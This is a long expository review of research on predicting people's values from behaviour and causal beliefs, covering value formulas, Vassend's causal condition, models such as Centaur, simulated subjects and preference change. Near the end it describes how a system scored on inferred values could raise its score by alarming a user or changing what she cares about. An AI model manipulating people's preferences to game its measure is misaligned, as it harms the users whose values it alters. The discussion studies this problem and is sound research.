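People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can show, so a system that learns from behaviour has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalisation problem*. For example, De Font-Reaulx would rather not find a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had to run away from one there. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. A program that only picks the next song needs to predict which songs people like, but one that could affect whole countries would need to predict how people feel about disasters that have never happened.

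Companies such as Spotify use the choices of similar people to predict what someone will like. De Font-Reaulx expects this to work less well when an outcome matters to someone because of their personal circumstances, and not at all when the outcome has no precedent.

A system may also extrapolate the wrong feature of a person's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain things, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An AI healthcare assistant might then recommend family doctors who explain nothing. To test this, the researchers showed language models examples in which a user's choices always matched both a value, such as avoiding harm, and a superficial feature, such as formal language. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an option with only the value or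 one with only the feature. Nine models from 2024 and 2025, since replaced by newer ones, predicted the option with the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them to go by the value raised this to 33%.

Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the value and the feature fitted every example equally well. The models' answers were therefore consistent with the evidence.

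A person's other values are a further source of evidence. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey answers from 480 people in 12 countries. They had a language model write a profile of each person, removed one of 13 topics from the profile, and asked a model to predict the person's answers on that topic. It got 57% right, compared with 91% when the profile covered every topic and 52% when it was given a plain list of the person's other views instead. Accuracy was lower on topics where people disagreed more, so the model probably got some answers right by knowing what most people say. The method also doesn't represent why one value should go with another.

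De Font-Reaulx proposes to predict people's values from their reasons. People value most things for what they expect those things to bring about, so an observer who knows their basic values and causal beliefs can work out many of their other values. For example, most of us could predict that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, without knowing anything about the cousin's history with scorpions. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and believes that scorpions sting.

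### Intrinsic value plus impact

De Font-Reaulx turns this idea into a formula. The value of an outcome o to a person is its *intrinsic value* r(o), which is what it is worth to her apart from its effects, plus its expected impact on each other outcome x that she believes it affects:

```
V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over the affected outcomes x

Impact(o, x) =   [ V(x) P(x | o)     + V(not x) P(not x | o) ]
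               − [ V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o) ]
```

The probabilities are the person's own. The top line of the impact is what she expects with o, and the bottom line is what she expects without it.

In the flu-jab example, the jab is worth −1 in itself, flu is worth −10 and avoiding flu is worth 0. She believes her risk of flu is 0.3 with the jab and 0.5 without it, so the impact is (−10 × 0.3) − (−10 × 0.5) = 2. The jab is therefore worth −1 + 2 = 1 to her, the same as before.

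The formula can also give the value of things she has never come across. Suppose a company develops a nasal spray that she could use at home. If the bother of using it has a value of −0.2 to her and she believes it cuts her risk by 0.15, the spray's total value to her is −0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3. Before anyone offers her the spray, an observer can predict that she would prefer it to the jab.

A utility function that only ranks outcomes can't do this, because it leaves out why she values them. De Font-Reaulx points out that inverse reinforcement learning could have the same problem. A system that sees a woman get vaccinated might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then keep booking vaccinations for her even if she became immune to flu. In that case the impact would be zero and the vaccination would be worth −1.

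### Correcting the formula

De Font-Reaulx calls this version simplified and makes two corrections. One replaces P(x | o) with P(x | do(o)), so that the formula compares the effects of bringing o about with the effects of preventing it.

In the earlier example of an outbreak at work, women have the jab more often when there is an outbreak, which is also when they are more likely to catch flu. As a result, 36% of vaccinated women catch it, compared with 29% of unvaccinated women. With those figures, the uncorrected formula would value the jab at about −1.7. The do-operator makes the chance of an outbreak the same whether or not they have the jab, so the risk of flu is again 0.3 with the jab and 0.5 without it, and the jab's value is 1.

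The other correction replaces the conditional probability with the probability that x would happen if o did. In a structural causal model, this probability equals P(x | do(o)), so the correction changes nothing if the calculation already uses the do-operator.

Neither correction prevents the formula from counting an effect twice. Suppose the woman minds flu only because it would mean a week in bed, which is worth −10. Flu then has no intrinsic value, but it is still worth −10 because of what it leads to. If the sum includes both flu and the week in bed, the jab gets 2 units for each, and its value comes to 3 instead of 1.

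One way to avoid this is to sum only intrinsic values. The jab contributes −1, flu contributes 0, and the lower chance of a week in bed contributes 2, for a total of 1. Counting only the jab's direct effects would also work here, but not if the jab could itself put her in bed with a fever. The week in bed would then be both a direct effect of the jab and an effect of flu, and the formula would count part of it twice.

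Adding up intrinsic values assumes that one outcome doesn't change how much another matters. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of relieving a patient's symptoms and a 50% chance of causing a bad reaction. To the patient, the reaction has a value of −30 without relief, but only −20 with it. The reaction therefore lowers the expected value by 10 if the two effects always occur together and by 15 if they never do. The formula uses each effect's probability separately, so it gives the same result in both cases.

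People often want a combination of things without wanting each of them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that someone can want to be beaten up and receive a billion dollars in compensation without wanting to be beaten up. The formula handles this example as long as the person believes the beating would lead to the money. It has more trouble with combinations whose parts aren't connected in this way.

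### How much the formula can predict

The formula fits any set of values if an observer can choose the intrinsic values freely. If the woman valued the jab at 7 instead of 1, the observer could set the jab's intrinsic value to 5 and the formula would still hold. The formula makes predictions only if most things have no intrinsic value, or if there is separate evidence of their intrinsic values.

De Font-Reaulx lists things people value that seem to have little in common, including fast cars, freedom of speech, a goal by Liverpool and the survival of the tiger. Some people value the tiger's survival for its own sake. An observer who knew this could work out that they would value a new nature reserve, but couldn't have derived their concern for tigers from their wish to be healthy. So the formula reduces the value generalisation problem to learning people's intrinsic values. This makes the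 problem much easier if people have only a few intrinsic values, but not if they have thousands.

De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research as evidence that people compute expected values. This supports the general idea that people value things as means, but doesn't show that a person's values are all consistent with one another. People can also keep valuing something after it has stopped serving its purpose.

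Suppose the woman learns that she is immune to flu but still has the jab every October. She may not have reconsidered the jab. She may have come to enjoy the visit, in which case its intrinsic value has changed. Or the graph may be missing an effect, such as a chat with the nurse. An observer could remind her that she is immune. If she then stopped going, the most likely explanation would be that she hadn't reconsidered. If she carried on, the observer could see whether she still went when the nurse was away. Without these checks, it would be a mistake to infer from her jabs that she dreads flu.

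### Values that rest on false beliefs

The value that de Font-Reaulx's smoker places on smoking depends on his mistaken belief that it is nearly harmless. Suppose smoking gives him 3 units of pleasure and a serious illness would subtract 50. If he believes that smoking raises his risk of illness by 0.01, its value to him is 3 − (0.01 × 50) = 2.5. If the true increase is 0.2, the formula gives 3 − (0.2 × 50) = −7.

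An observer with only a list of his utilities would see the 2.5 but couldn't calculate the −7. The causal model gives both but doesn't settle which one an AI system should act on, and de Font-Reaulx leaves that open. A system that acted on the 2.5 would buy him cigarettes that he would refuse if he knew the facts. One that acted on the −7 would overrule him based on its own estimate of the risk, which might also be wrong.

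Often the system could just tell him. If he believed it, the two figures would match, and he could decide for himself. This doesn't help if he refuses to believe it, or if he is unconscious and somebody has to decide for him. The news might also change his intrinsic values, for instance by spoiling his enjoyment of smoking, which would lower the corrected value below −7.

Some beliefs are harder to correct than a belief about smoking. A woman may pray for her sick brother because she believes prayer will help him. A system that replaced her belief with its own would conclude that she has little reason to pray, and many people would think the system had misunderstood what she values. So anyone who uses corrected values needs to decide which beliefs a system may correct.

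### Vassend's condition

De Font-Reaulx describes how a person's values are related, and Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for how they *ought* to be related. In the research project *Towards a Theory of Rational Desire*, Vassend argues that desires can fail to fit the world, just as beliefs can be false. The project's example is somebody who lives in Alaska and detests snow. Vassend is rejecting what Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, describes as a widespread consensus, broadly following David Hume, that rationality places no requirements on desires as such. Decision theorists likewise usually treat utilities as matters of taste that only have to be consistent.

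Vassend's condition only restricts how the value of one thing may depend on another, so it doesn't require anyone to like snow. For example, the value of taking a headache pill normally depends on whether you have a headache, because you believe the pill relieves headaches. If you learned that the pill does nothing, its value to you should no longer depend on whether you have a headache.

To state the condition exactly, Vassend defines the *conditional value* of x given y as the amount x adds once y is already there:

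u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

If a week in bed is worth −10 to the woman, and flu together with a week in bed is also worth −10, then flu adds nothing to the week in bed. If she also minds the aching, the two together might be worth −12, and flu would add −2. Vassend proves that, given some mild assumptions, this difference is the only definition of added value that doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale and zero point of utility.

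Under this condition, the value a variable adds doesn't depend on anything else in the graph once its direct effects are fixed, except possibly its direct or indirect causes. This mirrors the usual rule for probabilities, in which a variable's probability doesn't depend on anything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed.

The condition applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. Vassend gives the example of orange juice and a medicine that together cause a nasty side effect. If the graph leaves out the side effect, the value of the juice will seem to depend on the medicine for no reason.

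Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions:

- A variable affects later events only through its direct effects, so once those are fixed, later events don't change what it adds.
- An intervention doesn't change the utilities in parts of the graph that it leaves alone.
- The value of an intervention depends only on what it causes.

The last assumption is a central idea of causal decision theory, which says that people should choose acts for their effects. It fits a doctor choosing a treatment better than someone deciding whether to keep a promise. But Vassend says only that the assumptions are sufficient for the condition, so the condition might still hold when one of them fails.

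### The antibiotic example

Vassend's main example is a doctor deciding whether to give a patient an antibiotic.

```
antibiotic -------> symptom relief
antibiotic -------> adverse reaction
risk factor ------> adverse reaction
symptom relief ---> length of stay, welfare
adverse reaction -> length of stay, welfare
length of stay ---> welfare
```

The full graph also has something that influences whether the doctor prescribes the antibiotic, and another influence on symptom relief, which makes eight variables.

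The antibiotic's direct effects are symptom relief and the adverse reaction. Once the doctor supposes, for example, that the patient will get relief and have no reaction, the risk factor should not change how much value the antibiotic adds. The risk factor mattered only because it made a reaction more likely. If researchers found that it doesn't cause reactions, the condition would require the doctor to value the antibiotic the same whether or not the patient has the risk factor.

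Vassend proves that the condition is equivalent to a rule for adding up values. The total utility of a set of variables that includes all their direct effects is a sum with one *local term* for each variable, which is its value given its direct effects:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = sum of u(Xᵢ | direct effects of Xᵢ).

In one of Vassend's examples, a patient receives the antibiotic, gets relief, has an adverse reaction, leaves hospital quickly and ends up in good health. In his invented numbers, good health is worth 100, the short stay 0, relief 10 and the reaction −30. The antibiotic itself adds −5 when there is both relief and a reaction, so the total is 75. (One sentence in the paper gives −15 for the antibiotic, but the total uses −5.) For the same patient without a reaction, the antibiotic itself adds 5 and the total is 115.

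Each local term is the part of a variable's value that remains once its direct effects are given, so no value is counted twice. In the flu jab example, the local terms are −10 for the week in bed, 0 for flu given the week in bed, and −1 for the jab and its discomforts. Weighting these by her probabilities gives an expected utility of −4 with the jab and −5 without it. The difference is 1, which is also what de Font-Reaulx's formula gives.

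The risk factor still matters to the doctor's decision. Suppose this patient will have relief, a short stay and good health whatever happens, and the chance of a reaction is 10% without the risk factor and 60% with it. Giving the antibiotic then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 115 + 0.1 × 75 = 111 without the risk factor and 0.4 × 115 + 0.6 × 75 = 91 with it. The condition applies only to how good each combination of outcomes is, and the probabilities come from the ordinary causal graph.

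### Asking for values in causal order

The sum also gives an order in which to ask people for their values, starting with final outcomes and working back to the causes.

1. Ask how good it is for the patient's welfare to be high or low.
2. Ask what a long or short stay adds, given the patient's welfare.
3. Ask what relief and an adverse reaction each add, given the stay and the patient's welfare.
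4. Ask what the antibiotic adds, given relief and the reaction.

The answers have to be on a common scale. For this, Vassend suggests standard methods from decision analysis, in which people compare hypothetical lotteries over the outcomes.

Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, noted that without any structure, each possible state of the world might need its own utility. Eight variables with two values each have 2⁸ = 256 possible states. With the local terms, a variable with two direct effects needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers, one with a single direct effect needs 4, and a final outcome needs 2. The antibiotic graph needs 42 numbers in total.

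The saving is small in small graphs. Describing the antibiotic, its two direct effects, the length of stay and the patient's welfare takes 30 numbers instead of 32. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables, as long as none of them has many direct effects. Twenty variables with at most two direct effects each take no more than 160 numbers, instead of about a million.

There are fewer questions, but they are stranger. To answer the third, a patient has to say how much relief is worth on top of the shorter stay and better health it leads to. A patient who values relief partly because it means going home sooner may include that benefit in the answer, and the sum will then count it twice. Vassend's paper doesn't report testing the procedure with people, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

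Earlier utility graphs mostly recorded whichever dependencies a person happened to have. Vassend's method takes the dependencies from the causal graph instead, which saves the work of finding them but makes the answers depend on getting the causes right. An analyst can also use this structure to place the utility nodes in an influence diagram. Each variable with a non-zero local term gets its own utility node, with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects.

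### Updating values when the graph changes

The local terms also show which values a person needs to reconsider when her causal beliefs change. An intervention on a variable cuts the arrows into it, so its direct causes lose one of their effects, and only the terms for those causes need revising. For example, if a hospital gives the patient another drug that prevents adverse reactions, only the terms for the direct causes of those reactions need revising.

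| Local term | Patient has a reaction | Hospital prevents reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | 100 | 100 |
| Short stay, given health | 0 | 0 |
| Relief, given stay and health | 10 | 10 |
| Adverse reaction, given stay and health | −30 | Left out |
| Antibiotic, given its direct effects | −5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 112 |

The doctor has to reconsider the value of the antibiotic but can keep the values for relief, length of stay and health. The risk factor also loses its effect, though this sum doesn't include it. The condition determines which term to revise but not its new value. Vassend assumes it is 2, although in the original graph the antibiotic was worth 5 with relief and no reaction.

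A newly discovered shared effect works in a similar way. If orange juice and a medicine together cause a side effect, the person adds a term for the side effect and revises the terms for the juice and the medicine. The other terms stay the same, so the amount of work depends on how many variables the discovery involves, not on the size of the graph.

These rules assume that the person knows which graph is correct. Vassend lists uncertainty about the graph, and graphs with loops, as problems for later work.

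### What the condition allows and rules out

Although Vassend's condition is based on effects, it allows people to value things because of their history, since it exempts a variable's causes from the screening off. For example, a runner may treasure a medal she won and care little about an identical one she found in the street. Some consequentialists would say that the history should make no difference once she has the medal, but the condition doesn't require this.

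De Font-Reaulx's formula works less well for the medal. It gives the medal a single intrinsic value, and applying the do-operator amounts to putting the medal in her drawer without her running the race. To get the right answer, an observer would have to treat "a medal she won" and "a medal she found" as different outcomes.

Duties can fit the condition in a similar way. On some views, the worth of an act depends on its motive. A motive is a cause of the act, so the condition allows this as long as the motive is in the graph. But how bad lying is might also depend on whether utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right if they produce the most well-being, is true. Vassend says the truth of utilitarianism can't be a variable in a causal graph, so the condition doesn't cover it.

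The model allows goods to interact in some cases. Vassend points out that two effects of the same cause can affect each other's value once that cause is given. For example, given that the patient has had the antibiotic, an adverse reaction may be less bad if the symptoms have gone. Two variables can also interact through a shared effect, as the orange juice and the medicine do.

The condition is hard to accept when somebody cares about how two unconnected things compare. Suppose a woman wants two strangers on different continents to have an equal chance of getting a vaccine. Neither stranger's chance affects the other's, and the two chances have no shared cause or effect in the graph. The condition then requires her to place the same value on an improvement in one stranger's chance whatever the other's chance is, which rules out caring about equality for its own sake.

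She can't avoid this by adding "equality" to the graph, because the two chances determine it by definition instead of causing it. She could add her distress at hearing about the inequality, but then the graph would represent her as caring about her distress. If a single health ministry supplied both strangers, the condition would allow her to care about equality given what the ministry did. It seems odd for this to depend on who supplied the vaccine, so the problem in cases like this seems to be the condition rather than the woman.

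The condition also allows people to value things that have lost their purpose. A woman who knows that the flu jab is useless can still value it for its own sake as much as she likes. But she can't value it *more* in winters with an outbreak if the jab and the outbreak no longer have any effect in common. The smoker doesn't violate the condition by enjoying a habit he believes is harmless, because the condition covers how to value things given a causal graph, not how to find the right graph.

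Vassend suggests that the condition could help inverse reinforcement learning by excluding reward functions with the wrong dependencies. But the condition can't exclude the case of the woman who longs for flu and always picks what is worse for her, because if a set of utilities satisfies the condition, so does the same set with every sign reversed.

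## Testing the model on new situations and over time

A finished model of the woman's choice predicts how often she will have the flu jab, what she would do if the clinic closed, and how much she would like a nasal spray she has never been offered. Researchers can test these predictions with four checks, each harder to pass than the last.

### Four checks

The researcher first checks whether the model can recover known values from simulated choices. A computer simulates the choices of women whose dislike of flu (D) is 10 units and for whom the jab's inconvenience (K) is 1, and the researcher fits the model to those choices. With 200 women who expect the jab to cut their risk by 0.2 and 200 who expect no benefit, the estimated dislike will fall between about 7.8 and 12.2 in 95% of simulations. But if every woman expects a cut of 0.2, the choices determine only that 0.2 × D − K = 1. A dislike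 of 15 and an inconvenience of 2 also fit that equation, and simulating more women won't show which pair is right.

Next, the researcher fits the model to some real choices and uses it to predict others. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual choice, averaged over choices, so lower is better. Giving each of two options a 50% chance every time scores 0.69. If a woman has the jab 73% of the time, even a perfect model of her scores 0.58, because her choices are partly random. Psychologists call this limit the *noise ceiling*.

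In the third check, the researcher predicts the effect of an intervention that was not used to fit the model. For example, the researcher might use a model fitted to the effects of leaflets to predict the effect of a payment. McFadden's forecast for the BART trains was a test of this kind.

The last check repeats the questions with the same person months later. Some inconsistency is normal even when nothing about the person has changed. A woman with a steady 73% chance of having the jab each winter will choose differently in two given winters 39% of the time.

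| Check | What failure looks like | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Recover known parameters | Estimates stay spread out however many choices the computer simulates | The data can't identify the parameters |
| Recover known parameters | Estimates settle on the wrong numbers | A mistake in the fitting |
| Predict held-out choices | The model does well on the fitted choices and badly on new ones | Too many parameters for the data |
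| Predict held-out choices | The model does badly on both, but a more flexible predictor does well | A missing variable or a wrong equation |
| Predict a new intervention | Ordinary choices fit, but the predicted effect is too large or too small | A confounder or a missing arrow |
| Repeat later | Answers differ more than the model's noise allows | A change in beliefs, values or something the graph omits |

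The checks still can't rule out the woman with every sign reversed, whose model would pass all four whenever Maria's does.

### Predictors without a causal graph

A model doesn't need an explicit causal graph to pass the second check. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 problems involving risky gambles. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also reproduced the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory, on which each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before, and showed that the value people give an outcome depends on context in ways that no theory had formalised.

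*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 160 psychological experiments. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on text records of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The resulting model, Centaur, uses the instructions and everything that has happened so far in an experiment to assign a probability to each possible response. The table shows its scores on people and tasks that were not in the training data.

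| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what a person did, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The comparison put the specialised models at some disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone.

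A model can predict people's choices well one at a time and still have the wrong mechanism. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a task with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that mostly repeats the last choice predicts people quite well, because people rarely switch, but when it plays by itself it never adapts to the swap. When Centaur played by itself, some runs also stayed with the machine that now paid out less often.

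Binz and colleagues let Centaur play another slot-machine task by itself and found that it scored about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues examined the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect the task was designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn.

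Critics have also asked whether Centaur uses the experiments' content at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur didn't follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, though less well than with the real instructions. It may have relied on patterns in the earlier responses. Oh and Gobet tested that explanation on smaller models trained on the same data. Hiding what people saw and what feedback they got removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone can't explain these models' accuracy.

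That result answers the objection that Centaur relies on a simple shortcut, but it doesn't show whether Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that it lacks basic human limits and behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur is also hard to use for inferring values. An observer can change the text given to Centaur, which is like giving the woman a leaflet, but the model has no labelled variable for her dislike of flu. It might correctly predict that she has the jab 73% of the time without showing whether she fears flu or wants to please the nurse.

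Such a predictor can still help researchers find an explicit model. Binz and colleagues studied people who chose between two products rated by four experts of different reliability. Another language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In those choices, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. People can read the new model, which combines the two considerations, and it fitted as well as Centaur.

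In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search. For 25 rounds, language models proposed theories of how people choose between products and designed experiments to tell the theories apart, while Centaur supplied the answers. In ten experiments on real people, the best theory's predictions of the share of people choosing each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 and 40 for two standard theories. Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur only had to be right about the differences between rival theories, and they expect the method to fail when the rivals make similar predictions or the experiments differ too much from Centaur's training data.

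### Experiments on simulated people

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, built such experiments around an explicit structural causal model. Given only the phrase "two people bargaining over a mug", their system proposed an outcome (whether a deal happens) and three causes: the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug. It then created buyers and sellers with different combinations of these attributes, all played by GPT-4. After they bargained, it asked them what happened and estimated how strongly each cause affected the outcome.

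The graph determines the design of the experiment, which has to vary each proposed cause independently of the others. In one scenario, all three proposed causes affected the chance of a deal. In another, a simulated judge set lower bail for a remorseful defendant, but the number of cases the judge had already heard that day made no difference.

The simulations also produced information that GPT-4 did not give when asked directly. Its direct guesses at the strengths of the arrows were usually in the right direction but 13.2 times too large on average. In a simulated auction, the final price stayed close to the second-highest amount any bidder was willing to pay, as auction theory predicts, while GPT-4's direct guesses were far off. Auction theory is a useful benchmark, but GPT-4 may have learned it from textbooks. Without matching experiments on people, the fitted graphs describe only how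 GPT-4 plays buyers, sellers and judges.

Later comparisons with real people have been mixed. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects, and the simulated effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a test on 156 published studies. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. These false positives are a serious problem for drawing causal graphs, which depend as much on the missing arrows as on the ones present.

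Simulating a particular person is even harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the participant in 19 new studies.

| Information given to the language model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
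| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers scored 62.9% for accuracy, so the first column overstates how well the twins did. An earlier study of digital twins reported much higher correlations, but it compared each person's answers with their twin's across questions. A twin can score well on that measure by giving popular answers. Peng and colleagues tested, one question at a time, whether the twins differed from one another as the people did, which is what an observer of individual values needs to know.

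*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on responses from 208,021 people. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting those responses, and the loss was larger in newer models. Adding a person's age, nationality and questionnaire results hardly helped. Training on human behaviour did improve predictions. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than the model it was built from. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) improved predictions for unseen studies by training on people's individual responses in past experiments.

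Hullman and colleagues recommend using simulated people to explore ideas, and combining them with real people to confirm an effect. Suppose a leaflet raises vaccination by 20 percentage points in a large simulation. For a smaller group, researchers have both real and simulated responses, which show an increase of 12 points among the real people and 20 in the simulation. Subtracting this 8-point error from the large simulation's result gives a corrected estimate of 12 points. The correction removes the bias if the smaller group is representative, but how much it improves precision depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals' responses. If the correlation between simulated and real responses is 0.2, even unlimited simulated responses would improve the estimate of an average only as much as recruiting 4% more people.

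### Carrying an effect to another population

An effect measured correctly in one group of people may be different in another. *Transportability* is the question of when an experimental result from one population or setting can be combined with non-experimental observations from another to give the correct effect in the second.

Take a town where half the women have an on-site clinic, which makes inconvenience 1 instead of 3. An experiment there convinces women who thought the jab useless that it cuts their risk by 0.2. Vaccination rises by 46.2 points among women with a clinic and 22.2 among the rest, or 34.2 on average. In a nearby city, only 10% of women have a clinic. If the city differs in no other relevant way, the effect there will be 0.1 × 46.2 + 0.9 × 22.2 = 24.6 points. The general formula for this case is

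P\*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

where z is whether a woman has a clinic and the star marks the city. The first factor needs an experiment, but only in the town. The second needs only a count in the city. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim proved in 2011 when such a calculation works. As PabloAMC summarises the condition, it must be possible to split the answer into factors that involve interventions and factors that involve the difference between populations, with no factor involving both.

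The causal graph shows where the populations differ. Here the difference affects only who has a clinic. If women in the city also disliked flu by 5 units instead of 10, the true effect would be 9 points, and counting clinics would not reveal the error. The observer would have to measure dislike in both places or run a new experiment. Leaving values unmeasured is therefore a problem, because they are among the things most likely to differ between populations.

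The same problem is worse with simulated subjects. The equation that turns information into a choice may differ between a language model and a person, and if it does, reweighting by age or income will not make the language model's results apply to people.

### Limits on predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even when a single agent's goals are fixed, its past behaviour may not determine what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much past behaviour does determine. Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent maximises expected utility and is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about what each action does in the familiar environment are correct. The observer has records of actions, circumstances and utilities in that environment.

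In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The records are consistent with five equally common types of patient, two of which have a certain blood pressure. At that blood pressure, A makes both types healthy and B makes only one healthy. The system then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level.

For the two types that already had it, A's advantage over B is 0.2, or one fifth of all patients. The records don't show how the other three types would respond if their blood pressure were changed. The system might believe that A would make all three healthy and B none, or the reverse. So its expected advantage for A could be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

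If 80% of patients already had that blood pressure, the unknown part would be at most 0.2, so a known advantage of 0.3 would rule out B. Records from several environments narrow the range further. But the records rule out nothing if the observer knows that blood pressure will work differently but not how.

Bellot and colleagues derived these bounds for AI systems. To apply them to a person, an observer would need the following to hold.

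- She knows what each option does in familiar situations. The woman who thinks the jab cuts her risk by 0.2 when the true figure is 0.05 doesn't. Allowing probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 lowers the bottom of the range in the medical example from −0.4 to −0.55. An observer who had measured her beliefs could put them into the formula in place of the true frequencies.
- She reliably avoids options that are clearly worse. The paper allows for an agent that notices only differences above some threshold. Under the logit rule there is no such threshold, and even at a difference of 3 units she picks the worse option 5% of the time, so the observer could predict only what she will usually do.
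- The observer can see how good each outcome was for her. For an AI system this may be a recorded training score. For a person it is the very thing that the observer wants to learn. A substitute such as her health works only if the observer knows how closely it tracks what she wants.
- She wants the same things in the new environment as in the old one.

### When the target moves

People sometimes change their answers to moral questions within two weeks. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people in ten sessions which of two patients should get a kidney, changing only the order of the questions. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

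Changes in a person's answers between sessions could be noise. Someone who chooses the same patient with a constant probability of 92% will give different answers in about 15% of pairs of sessions. Noise should cause no more changes after a month than after a day, whereas a real change should make old answers less predictive as time passes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) looked for real change by following more than 400 people over three to five sessions. Answers to repeated kidney questions changed 6–20% of the time. The decision models that best fitted several participants also shifted significantly, and simple models predicted later answers less well than earlier ones.

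So some of the instability is probably more than noise, but it does not have to mean that participants' values changed. They may have grown tired, adopted a quicker rule, or thought harder because of the repeated questions. A researcher could show them their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by, although that might change their minds again.

A system that acts on its measurements of a person's values can also change those values. Suppose an app's designers score it by how much the jab benefits the woman, as inferred from her choices. If alarming messages double her dislike of flu to 20, the inferred benefit rises from 1 to 3 and the app seems to have improved, but her expected utility falls from −4 to −7 even with the jab. Scoring the app by her expected utility would create the opposite incentive, since the app could raise that utility from −4 to 0 by persuading her not to mind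 flu at all.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues study this problem formally, using reward functions that an AI system's actions can change. They compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for, such as satisfying the person's initial preferences or her later ones. Each definition either rewards some influence that the person might not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Measuring her preferences better would not solve this, because the designers would still have to choose which ones count.

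### Unrolling the graph over time

A causal graph can at least show where changes come from, if each period has its own variables so that feedback doesn't form a loop.

```
dislike 1 ----> jab 1
dislike 1 -----------------> dislike 2 ----> jab 2
jab 1 ----> app's message -> dislike 2
jab 1 ----> belief 2 ----------------------> jab 2
```

Her choice affects the app's next message, which affects what she later wants and chooses. An experimenter can set the message at random for some users, which cuts the arrow from jab 1 to the message. Any difference in later choices between those who got alarming messages and those who didn't is then the app's effect, not a change that would have happened anyway. To learn whether the messages changed users' dislike or their beliefs, the experimenter needs a further test, such as correcting everyone's beliefs.

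The measured effect of a change depends on when it is measured. Suppose the woman keeps 80% of her dislike of flu from one year to the next and the news adds a fixed amount each year. A campaign that adds 1 extra unit every year raises her dislike by 1 in the first year, by 2.4 by the third, and eventually by 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. A researcher who stopped after a year would find a fifth of the long-run effect. Beretta shows that some processes of this kind, if they settle down, correspond to an ordinary structural causal model of the settled state. That model is enough to predict the settled state, but not how long the process takes to reach it.

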